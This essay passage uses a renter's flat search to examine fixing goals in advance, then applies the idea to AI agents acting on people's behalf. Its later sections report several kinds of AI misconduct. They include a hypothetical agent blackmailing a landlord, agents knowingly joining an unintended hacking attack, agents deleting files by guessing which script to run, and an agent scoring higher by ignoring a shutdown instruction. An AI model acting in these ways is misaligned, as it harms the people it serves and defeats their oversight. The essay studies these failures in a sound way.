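The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found in 2005 that people do much the same when they evaluate job applicants. Their participants read about men and women applying to be chief of police. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were the reverse. Participants tended to rate whichever strengths the male applicant had as more important for the job, although they didn't think the men were more streetwise or better educated than women with the same record. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, they shifted the criteria in favour of the woman. In a further experiment, some participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared.

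In 2019, Charles Ebersole tested the same remedy on a large sample with a different question. He built on an experiment in which people who believed home care was better for children, but planned to use day care, read about two studies with different methods and opposite results. They favoured whichever method made day care look harmless. Ebersole asked some participants which method was more valid before telling them the results. As he had predicted, their prior beliefs had less influence on how they judged the evidence. This supports the remedy in general, though it doesn't replicate the result about police chiefs.

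Uhlmann and Cohen's remedy allowed people to know something about the applicants, as long as they committed themselves before learning one irrelevant fact. Similarly, a friend could give the renter a list of rents and commuting times without addresses or photographs, and tell her which flat was which only after she had settled her trade-off rate. She would know the range on offer, which people need to set sensible weights, but she couldn't adjust her rate to favour the flat with the balcony. If she values a balcony, she can add it as an attribute and decide how much extra rent it is worth.

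Fixing criteria early does not prevent them from being biased. A police force that requires fifteen years on patrol may exclude most women before anyone has applied.

### Fixed formulas against expert judgement

Even someone without a favourite may judge similar options differently on different days. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected evidence that simple formulas do better. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers gave the same students some years later. Adding up each student's test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the previous college, all on a common scale and with equal weights, gave a correlation of 0.48. (The committee's figure is shaky, because it covers only 23 students.)

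The table shows how well different methods predicted the outcome in four comparisons. A correlation of 1 would be perfect.

| Outcome | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
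| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The formulas in the second column used weights inferred from the judges' verdicts, and they beat the judges. Random weights did about as well, provided that each counted in the right direction, so the judges' particular weights added little. This suggests that the formulas didn't win just by applying the judges' policy without the judges' lapses. Dawes concludes that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining it. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features they had coded did.

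Weights matter so little in these cases because different weighted sums tend to agree. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes notes that this agreement depends on the attributes not being negatively correlated. If their correlation is r, the correlation between the two sums is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

Students with good grades often have good test scores too, so r is positive and the sums agree even more closely. Among the renter's original five flats, the cheaper of any two always has the longer commute, and r is about −0.95. The two sums correlate at about −0.63, so they tend to rank the flats in opposite orders. Equal weights may be good enough for picking strong candidates from a mixed pool, but they are unreliable once only undominated options are left.

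A more basic limitation is that all these comparisons need an agreed outcome to predict, such as a diagnosis or a grade. Nobody has a record of which flat was right for which renter. Dawes considers this problem for universities that hope to select students who will flourish professionally, which nobody can measure, and still advises adding up whatever surely points in the right direction. That is reasonable, but without an outcome nobody can show that the formula did better than the person. If the renter departs from her formula, she may be inconsistent, or she may have noticed something it leaves out. An employer who hires every month can get an outcome by checking how recruits turn out, but few people rent enough flats to do the same.

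One of Dawes's warnings applies even without a measured outcome. A university that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent has to reject someone with a higher score, who may have an equal talent that nobody looked for. So if the renter lets the balcony count in favour of S, she should also look for advantages of R that aren't on her list.

### Separate ratings before an overall judgement

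A mixed procedure fixes the criteria in advance but leaves the final weighing to people. It goes back to Daniel Kahneman's work for the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers' overall impressions were poor predictors of how well recruits would do, so he had interviewers score six traits separately. The average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better. An intuitive judgement made *after* the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

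Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony later adapted this for company decisions as the mediating assessments protocol. As Lovallo explains in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, a board considering a takeover first lists the key questions, such as how much the merger would save and how good the other firm's managers are, then rates the evidence on each one separately. Members don't discuss the deal as a whole until they can see all the ratings, unless someone discovers a deal-breaker such as fraud. One venture capital firm that uses the protocol rates founders by comparing them with named founders it already knows, which gives the raters a reference point for qualities that are hard to judge in isolation.

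The protocol adds little work, and members of the firm said it saved time. They also pointed to several investments where they thought it had led to a better decision, but measuring its effects will take years. The structured job interviews that inspired it have much stronger support.

Lovallo advises against explicit weights, because executives dislike mechanical decisions and the criteria may interact. Without weights, though, the decision is open to the bias Uhlmann and Cohen found. A director who wants the deal can't easily inflate the rating for the managers, but once the ratings are shown, he can claim that the savings always mattered most. The board could make this harder by agreeing on a rough order of importance for the criteria before it sees any ratings.

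### Options that nobody has offered

In his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, Ralph Keeney argued that people usually begin with the options in front of them, and that this limits what they can achieve. He recommended beginning with values. A person asks why each thing she wants matters until she reaches something she wants for its own sake, then looks for new ways to get it.

The renter wants a short commute so that she is home before her children are asleep. Moving from Q to R would get her home 10 minutes earlier and cost her 100 euros a month. If her employer let her start and finish work an hour earlier, she could live in Q and get home 50 minutes earlier than she would from R. She won't find this option by looking at flats. Johannes Siebert and Keeney reported in 2015 that people who used a list of objectives as a prompt thought of more and better options.

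Dawes describes a public dispute in which this approach helped. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Opponents said the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides argued for or against particular bullets until the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They named three aims: stopping an attacker from firing back, avoiding serious injury and not endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each aim. One bullet was better than the standard one on all three, and less likely to injure people than the one the police had proposed. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

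The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three aims equally. This was not entirely neutral, because bullets that caused serious injuries nearly always endangered bystanders too, and so in effect one property counted twice. The weights determined which of eight undominated bullets won, but they weren't needed to show that the winner was better than the standard bullet.

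So the argument from imagination supports writing down objectives early, but not fixing how much each one matters or treating the first list as final. Seeing flats can remind people of objectives they overlooked, so the renter could write her list, look for options that serve it, and add to it as she goes.

### Who chooses what she sees

A letting agent decides which flats the renter sees and in what order. The order matters even in interactive methods, where people's final choices can depend on where they start. An organizer can also steer a result without changing anyone's mind. In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a flying club that had to vote on which aircraft to buy. They arranged the sequence of votes to favour the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

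Writing down goals beforehand gives people some protection against being steered. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that making a choice changes people's later preferences mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A renter who has thought about her rate is therefore probably harder to steer. Even if she changes her mind, she can see from her note how far she has moved.

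Kanwal and Tran want to limit how far AI systems move people's preferences in the first place. Their proposal compares a person's preferences after using a system with what they would have been under some baseline. Let θₜ be her preferences at time t, π the way the system behaves, and π₀ the baseline. The gap between them is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where E stands for the expected value and d measures distance. A system is acceptable only if the gap never exceeds a limit δ and the gaps at all times add up to no more than a budget B.

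Suppose a rental app shows expensive central flats first, and the baseline is a random order. With the random order, renters would consistently pay an average of 11 euros per minute saved. With the app, the average rises to 12, then 13, then 15. The gaps from the baseline are 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. If δ is 3 and B is 6, the app breaks both rules, because the last gap exceeds δ and the total exceeds B.

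This simple version has a loophole because it compares averages. If the app pushed half of its users down to 5 euros and the other half up to 17, the average would still be 11 and the measured gap would be zero. Someone also has to choose the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran accept that the right one depends on the setting. In education, it might be a human tutor. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. Their other conditions include that the person should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it, and that the system shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. The proposal is a sketch that doesn't yet give values for the limits and includes no tests.

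Writing goals first doesn't remove outside influence either, because whoever asks for the goals also influences them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Likewise, the renter may give a different trade-off between money and travel time when asked how much she would pay to avoid a long commute than when asked how much longer she would travel to save money. She could answer both questions and have the agent show her the flats twice, starting once with the cheapest and once with the most expensive. If her answers disagree, she has reason to think further before trusting any of them.

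### Saving effort and resisting temptation

Advance goals also save time. If each viewing takes two hours, requirements that cut the renter's list from thirty flats to five would save her 50 hours. In a market where flats go within a day, she may be able to get one only by using a rule she has already thought through. However, she may never see a flat she would have preferred. She can check for this in little extra time by viewing one or two flats that narrowly fail her requirements, and relax the limits if she likes them.

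She may also want a limit because she expects to be tempted. Kanwal and Tran describe present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In a common model, a person multiplies the value of everything later by a factor such as 0.7. Suppose the pleasure of signing for a beautiful flat is worth 100 to the renter when she signs, and the savings she would give up are worth 120 to her later. A month beforehand, both are in the future, so she compares 70 with 84 and prefers to save. When the time comes to sign, she compares 100 with 84 and signs, although she has learned nothing new about the flat or herself.

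Some people will accept restrictions to prevent this. In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and 202 clients opened one. After a year, average savings among all 710 had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group.

A drawback of binding rules is that they restrict people who have learned something as firmly as people who are tempted. In the same year, Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos analysed the best rule for someone who expects both to learn something and to be tempted. They found that it always includes a minimum level of saving, and that under certain conditions it needs no other restriction. The equivalent for the renter is a cap on rent that leaves her free to choose any flat within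 it. If a flat makes her want to raise the cap, she can wait a week before deciding, since a temptation may have faded by then but a reason she has learned should still convince her.

### What to fix and what to leave open

These arguments support fixing different goals at different times:

| When | What to settle | The renter's example |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | Objectives, conditions that nothing can offset, and caps against temptation | Evenings with her children, step-free access if she needs it, at most 1300 euros to protect her savings |
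| Once she knows the range on offer, but not which flat is which | Trade-off rates | 11 euros a minute for commutes of 12 to 55 minutes |
| After seeing the flats | New considerations, and limits that were only guesses | Looking after a landlord, or her guess that she couldn't bear more than 45 minutes on a train |

Someone who chooses repeatedly, such as an employer, can be stricter and revise the criteria only between decisions. Lovallo recommends reviewing past decisions to see which assessments misled people, then changing the list for the next round. An employer who finds that a criterion was useless can drop it without knowing which of the next applicants will benefit.

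In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose a pattern for revising goals during a choice, called "branch and compare goals". The current authorized goal stays in force while people explore alternatives in separate branches. They compare the predicted consequences, record their reasons for any change, and submit it to whoever has the authority to approve it. In one example, a community choosing between local energy plans has an authorized goal that favours high output, and some residents explore a branch that gives more weight to preserving land. The forecasts can stay the same while the residents work out what they value. An AI planning system doesn't switch to the new goal just because someone expressed interest in it in conversation.

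Zhu and colleagues tested the pattern only by reasoning through a hypothetical case, and they acknowledge that existing tools for tracking versions and approvals may be enough. They also warn that the branches offered can restrict what people consider, so participants must be able to reject all of them. For low-stakes, reversible choices, the procedure may not be worth the effort.

A sheet of paper is enough for the renter and the friend who will sign her lease to keep track of her goals. He follows the latest version she has approved. For each change, the sheet lists the old goal, the new goal, what she saw in between and why she changed her mind. He can then challenge a change by applying the new goal to every flat, including those she has turned down.

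Suppose she wants S and proposes to raise her rate from 11 to 16 euros a minute, since S beats R only at rates above 15. He points out that V, which she rejected earlier, costs 50 euros more than S but saves 5 minutes, so at 16 euros a minute she should prefer V to S. If she still wants S, she wants it for some reason other than the commute. At her old rate, S is worse than R by 40 euros a month, so she has to decide whether the balcony is worth 40 euros a month to her.

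## What follows for AI systems that act on goals given in advance?

The renter's friend can do little with her note except compare the flats on the market. An AI agent could also look for deals that nobody has advertised. Suppose it persuades R's landlord to cut the rent from 1100 euros to 950 in return for a five-year lease. On rent and commuting time, this offer dominates both Q and the old R, and at 11 euros a minute it totals 1280, far less than any of the original five flats. But the renter may want to move in two years. She didn't mention lease length in her note because every flat she had heard of came with a lease of the usual length.

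A more ruthless agent might get the same discount by threatening to report the landlord's illegal loft conversion, which her note doesn't forbid either. Law and custom fill this gap, as they do in incomplete contracts. Any modern language model can identify blackmail as wrong, but recognizing that an action is wrong isn't always enough to prevent it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. According to the research organisation METR, the AI agents recognized that the attack was unintended and took part anyway. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A better-written goal could have dealt with the five-year lease but would have done little about the hacking.

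### Requirements for a system that surprises people

Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, treat the safety of very capable AI as a requirements problem familiar to software engineers. Such problems usually arise because requirements are ambiguous or incomplete. Formal logic reduces ambiguity, but someone still has to specify which real objects the symbol for "paperclip" refers to, and a system can misinterpret a loose specification. They see no general solution to incompleteness.

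Kaindl and Ferdigg also point out that, unlike ordinary software, an advanced AI system may form its own goals while it runs, as the renter's agent would if it decided to collect landlords' secrets. Requirements theory covers the goals of the people who commission a system. It allows an adaptive system to switch between configurations, but each configuration must satisfy those people's requirements. Kaindl and Ferdigg call for a theory that covers both people's goals and the system's own, but they don't supply one. They add that even a perfect specification wouldn't restrain a malevolent system.

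People also leave things out because they misjudge what the system will do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine someone who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The user had expected it to climb a ladder for the good leaves, but it can't climb. Asking "are you sure that's all you want?" wouldn't have helped, because it hadn't occurred to the user that they needed to specify good leaves.

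If the user describes how the robot should make the tea, the robot can work out that she expects to end up with tea from good leaves and a ladder standing by the cupboard. Her true goal must be some part of that result. The robot can ask her whether the leaves and the ladder matter, and if only the leaves do, it can find another way to reach them. The renter's agent could also ask about the result she expects. If the renter pictures the agent ringing landlords and signing an ordinary lease, that result includes the length of the lease, so the agent has a reason to ask about it. But the agent must have some idea of what she believes it will do, and its description of the world must include lease lengths.

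### One reward or several?

In 2021, the AI researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that the reward can be a single number. In one of their examples, an agent gets a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually start a company.

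The thesis has better support for goals than the pebbles provide. If a person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, one number per outcome captures them completely, including which trade-offs she would make and which risks she would take. A designer who knew those numbers would gain nothing by storing rent and commuting time separately.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues had taken the opposite view in 2018. They argued that ethical, legal and safety rules all require an agent to consider factors that may conflict, so it should keep a separate utility for each. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues apply this argument to the new thesis, objecting that weighted sums can't select some Pareto-optimal options, such as flat Z, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. But a single score doesn't have to be a weighted sum,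 and a curved score can select Z.

Their argument about changing goals is stronger. An agent that records rent and commuting time separately can recalculate every total as soon as the renter changes the rate at which they trade one for the other. If it has stored only the totals, it must examine the flats again. Separate objectives also let people see afterwards which trade-off led to a bad result. With a single score, the agent can report only that its action scored highest.

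Vamplew and colleagues think that a single reward is dangerous as well as limiting. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment of an AI system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They propose a cycle in which an agent learns good policies for many trade-offs, selects one and acts. People then review the outcome and may change the trade-off, train the agent further or add an objective that nobody had listed. Until someone adds the missing objective, however, an agent with two objectives cannot take the five-year lease into account any more than an agent with one can.

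### Letting people pick

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, suggest a simpler approach in which the system finds the undominated options without being told any preferences, and a person picks one and can undo the choice.

This avoids stating weights, but the renter would still see the wrong menu. If the agent considers only rent and commute, the five-year offer keeps the ordinary lease on R off the menu, just as flat L kept R off it. If the agent considers everything that might matter, dominance rules out very little. Undoing a choice works for a draft email, but a signed lease can be undone only if the landlord agrees.

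Brcic and Yampolskiy also catalogue results about what AI can't do, several of which concern goals. They list as proved that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences without further assumptions, even if the observer favours simple explanations. For example, a renter who takes T may love short commutes or may be bad at comparing prices. Other proved results, including Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, concern combining the goals of several people. They list the impossibility of perfectly unambiguous communication in natural language as proved only under strict assumptions. The claim closest to the renter's problem, that no written code can match people's moral judgement in all circumstances, is a conjecture. None of these entries shows that one person's goals can't settle her choices among unseen options. The theorems about value functions show that her goals can settle them if her preferences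 meet the conditions.

### Is the fault in closing the goals?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, whose first version appeared in December 2025, argues that any fixed statement of human values will fail a sufficiently capable and autonomous system. The argument combines three older problems:

- Records of what people do can't establish what they ought to value, as David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" implies.
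- Human values have no common scale, according to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, so no single function can represent them.
- A system that changes the world also changes what the terms of its goals mean.

Each problem has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri thinks the remedies undermine one another. Richer data about behaviour is less useful if it records conflicts that no scale can resolve. Keeping several objectives avoids the need for a common scale, but works only if their meanings stay the same. New data could track changes in meaning, but people supply it in the old vocabulary. For example, designers may train an assistant to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. Over time, users come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets their approval, but asking for it may no longer serve its original purpose.

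Spizzirri objects to goals that can no longer change in response to the process they govern, not to specifying goals in general. Frequent retraining doesn't solve the problem, because it "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". An open specification would let the system revise both its goal and the concepts it uses to understand that goal, through continuing contact with people. Spizzirri accepts that closed goals are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

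How often people update a goal seems to matter more than this argument allows. The renter may leave her note unchanged from Monday to Friday without harm, as long as the agent signs nothing before she looks at it again. A closed goal does damage when the system takes an action that the next revision would have ruled out. Leaving a goal open to revision is also risky. An assistant that revised its idea of consent through contact with users who already trusted it too much might end up with one that is too easy to satisfy.

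Großmann also thinks that AI systems may shift the values people judge them by, but concludes that people should assess a system against a target they fixed beforehand, because otherwise they can call any bad result unintended. The two positions are compatible if each version of the goal has a date. The renter can change her note on Friday and still judge what the agent did on Tuesday by the note as it stood that day.

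Spizzirri names the strongest objection to the paper's argument, that "open specification" may be a placeholder for a solution. The paper lists properties that an open system should have, such as resolving conflicts case by case and resisting manipulation, but leaves how to build one to later papers. It also doesn't settle whether people could monitor such a system without imposing a fixed standard on it. The objection is serious because, without a rule for telling a good revision from a bad one, a designer can't use the idea to decide what the renter's agent should do about the five-year lease.

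### When should a system defer?

One answer is that the agent should ask her. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model to study when an AI system that aims to satisfy a person's preferences would let her overrule it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends this model to a system that learns those preferences from her choices. This system can carry out a new proposal, leave things as they are or defer to her.

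Say the agent has reserved R on an ordinary lease and then gets the five-year offer, which saves 150 euros a month. It thinks she is equally likely to mind the long lease as much as paying 90 euros a month or 190. The offer is therefore either 60 euros better for her than the ordinary lease or 40 worse. The table shows her average gain in euros a month, depending on how often she would pick the wrong lease if asked:

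| Her rate of mistakes | Agent signs at once | Agent keeps the ordinary lease | Agent asks her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong a quarter of the time | 10 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Wrong 40% of the time | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong half the time | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Asking is best as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. Now suppose the agent is certain that the offer is 60 euros better. If she is wrong a quarter of the time, asking her yields 45 euros on average, so the agent signs without asking. If she is never wrong, asking and signing yield the same amount, and any drawback to asking makes signing better.

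Benavoli and colleagues prove the general pattern for people who make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If the person makes no mistakes and questions are free, a system that is uncertain about her preferences always does best by deferring. If she does make mistakes, a system that is certain never does best by deferring, even if its certainty is unjustified. In 1000 simulations, an agent that kept a single best estimate of a person's preferences never deferred, unlike agents that tracked how uncertain their estimates were. An agent that is sure that only rent and commuting time matter has no reason to ask about anything else.

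Incomplete preferences create another problem. Suppose the renter regards both 9 and 13 euros a minute as reasonable rates, so neither Q nor R is better for her. If the agent makes her choose, she may settle on 9.5 on Monday and take Q, then settle on 12 on Tuesday and take R. Benavoli and colleagues show that the system will treat such a person as error-prone, although she has made no mistake. A system with no uncertainty about its own estimate will then stop deferring to her. They point out that developers usually train language models on this kind of forced choice between two answers.

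Their remedy is to let her say that neither option is better. This would also give the agent information that ordinary optimizers lack, as Wang complained. The agent then works with several utilities at once, and deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is never dominated. But this guarantee is weaker than before, because an undominated action needn't be the best one. The model also assumes that the person keeps the current arrangement unless the new one is better, so she ends up with whichever of Q and R the agent happens to reserve first.

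Benavoli and colleagues do want one goal, obeying a shutdown instruction, fixed in advance and placed above all others. A large bonus for obeying isn't enough. If obeying earns 100 points and each finished task earns 10, an agent with eleven tasks left scores higher by carrying on. A lexicographic rule puts the instruction first however many tasks remain. This rule works here because "shut down" is clear and people can prepare for the consequences. The same rule applied to "do not kill" might forbid the system from driving a car, since every journey carries some risk of killing someone.

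### Objectives that depend on the situation

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that a system has to determine which objectives apply before weighing them. Suppose a landlord asks a renter's AI agent for bank statements. The statements might belong to the renter, who has agreed to share them, or to her flatmate, who hasn't. If the agent scores actions only for helpfulness and general privacy risk, sending the statements and asking for permission may each get the same scores in both cases. Any fixed weights would then rank the two actions the same way both times, even though the agent should send the renter's statements and ask permission before sending the flatmate's.

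The proof is simple, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out weights altogether. If the agent also records whether the owner has consented, it can tell the cases apart. But it's hard to know that consent should be one of the variables, and the renter had the same difficulty with the five-year lease.

Under the proposal, a single score is good enough if it ranks actions much as the responsible people would, rarely leads to a breach of a binding constraint, and does both nearly as well under difficult conditions. A developer can test this for a particular task. The system also compares asking, refusing and referring a matter to a human with all its other possible actions, so asking a question does not count as failing to finish the job.

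Tests suggest that agents have often continued when they should have stopped. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine AI models 90 computer tasks with hidden problems. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guessed from the file names, and the wrong script deleted everything. Across the 30 ambiguous tasks, the agents started an undesirable course of action 74.0% of the time and completed it 42.6% of the time. Telling them to consider the context, or to reflect before acting, helped only partly. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably provoked such behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier.

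The ability to ask the user questions makes a large difference when an agent's instructions are ambiguous. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, one agent succeeded on 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and on none with ambiguous ones. Some agents that were worse at carrying out instructions did better on the ambiguous tasks because they could interact with the user. Developers can train agents to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question first for 85.6% of instructions that left something out, and judged correctly in about 84% of all cases whether it needed to ask. Agents using some other methods asked about as often but were worse at telling when a question was necessary.

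Such tests mostly concern information that the user already has. *AM-Bench* (2026), for instance, compares full and incomplete versions of the same task and scores them all against the same intended result. An agent that does well has learned to ask for missing details, such as which folder the user meant. That skill is useful, but a good score doesn't show that the agent would notice a consideration the user had never thought of.

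### Could the system predict her choice instead?

A capable model might not need to ask the renter anything. It could use her messages, past homes and spending to predict which flat she would choose after seeing all the options, and choose that one. This is the main alternative to both fixed goals and interactive methods. It would handle cases where she forgot to mention something, and it wouldn't take up her time.

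Research on whether language models can predict individuals' answers has had mixed results. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1000 people for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own when asked again two weeks later. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with simulated "twins" in 19 further studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were simulations given only people's demographics. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2, though detailed personal information improved it.

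Predictions can be highly accurate but only weakly correlated with people's actual choices. If three-quarters of renters would refuse a five-year lease, an agent that predicts refusal for everyone is right 75% of the time without any information about the individual renter. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier and answered survey questions, so current models with access to someone's messages may do much better. A developer could test this by letting people examine all the options before choosing, then comparing their choices with predictions made beforehand.

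Better models won't help if there is no single choice to predict. The renter might take S if she saw S first and R if she saw R first, and stand by either choice. The agent would then have to decide which order of viewings to imagine, and that decision would determine which flat it chose for her.

Even an accurate prediction doesn't give the agent the right to act on it. If the agent signs the five-year lease because it is 99% sure she would agree, she can still object that it committed her without asking, just as she could if her friend had done so. She may gladly let it book viewings based on the same kind of prediction. The difference is what she has authorized, and she can consider the agent's record when deciding what to authorize. Without permission to act, the agent can still use its prediction to decide what to show her first.

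She can also check a prediction more easily if she can see the reasoning behind it. If she sees that the agent expects her to refuse the long lease because she once planned to move abroad, she can tell it that she has dropped the plan. Großmann cites work on "cognitive alignment", which aims for AI systems that weigh considerations as the person does, as well as reaching the same choices.

### Too many decisions, or too little time

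Asking also has limits. Spizzirri objects that referring every conflict between values to a human "does not scale". If an agent makes 2000 decisions a day and each question takes half a minute to answer, the person needs almost 17 hours. If the agent asks only about the 20 decisions where her answer matters most, she needs ten minutes, but the agent has to pick the right 20. An agent that missed ambiguities at the same rate as *CLEAT*'s agent would miss about three of the 20.

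Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep control not to penalize a system for asking questions. This stops the system from avoiding questions to improve its score, but the user's time is still limited, and a user who faces hundreds of requests may start approving them unread. She can cover many decisions with one answer if she gives it as a rule, such as "never agree to more than two years". That rule is another goal fixed in advance, although she set it after seeing a case that made her think of it.

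An AI system sometimes has to make a decision before it can ask a person. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognizes an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. If it can't reach a responsible person, it can try to shut the factory down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there isn't time for a safe shutdown either. The system then has to act at once and report what it did, and people review the decision later.

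An AI system needs a fallback chosen before an emergency, and the safest one depends on the task. Stopping may be right for a production line but not for a car in the fast lane. The renter's agent faces a milder version of this problem when a landlord gives it ten minutes to accept. If she has told it to let such offers go, she will lose some good flats. She could instead tell it beforehand to accept any offer she can cancel free within a week, so that she can read the lease that evening and still back out.
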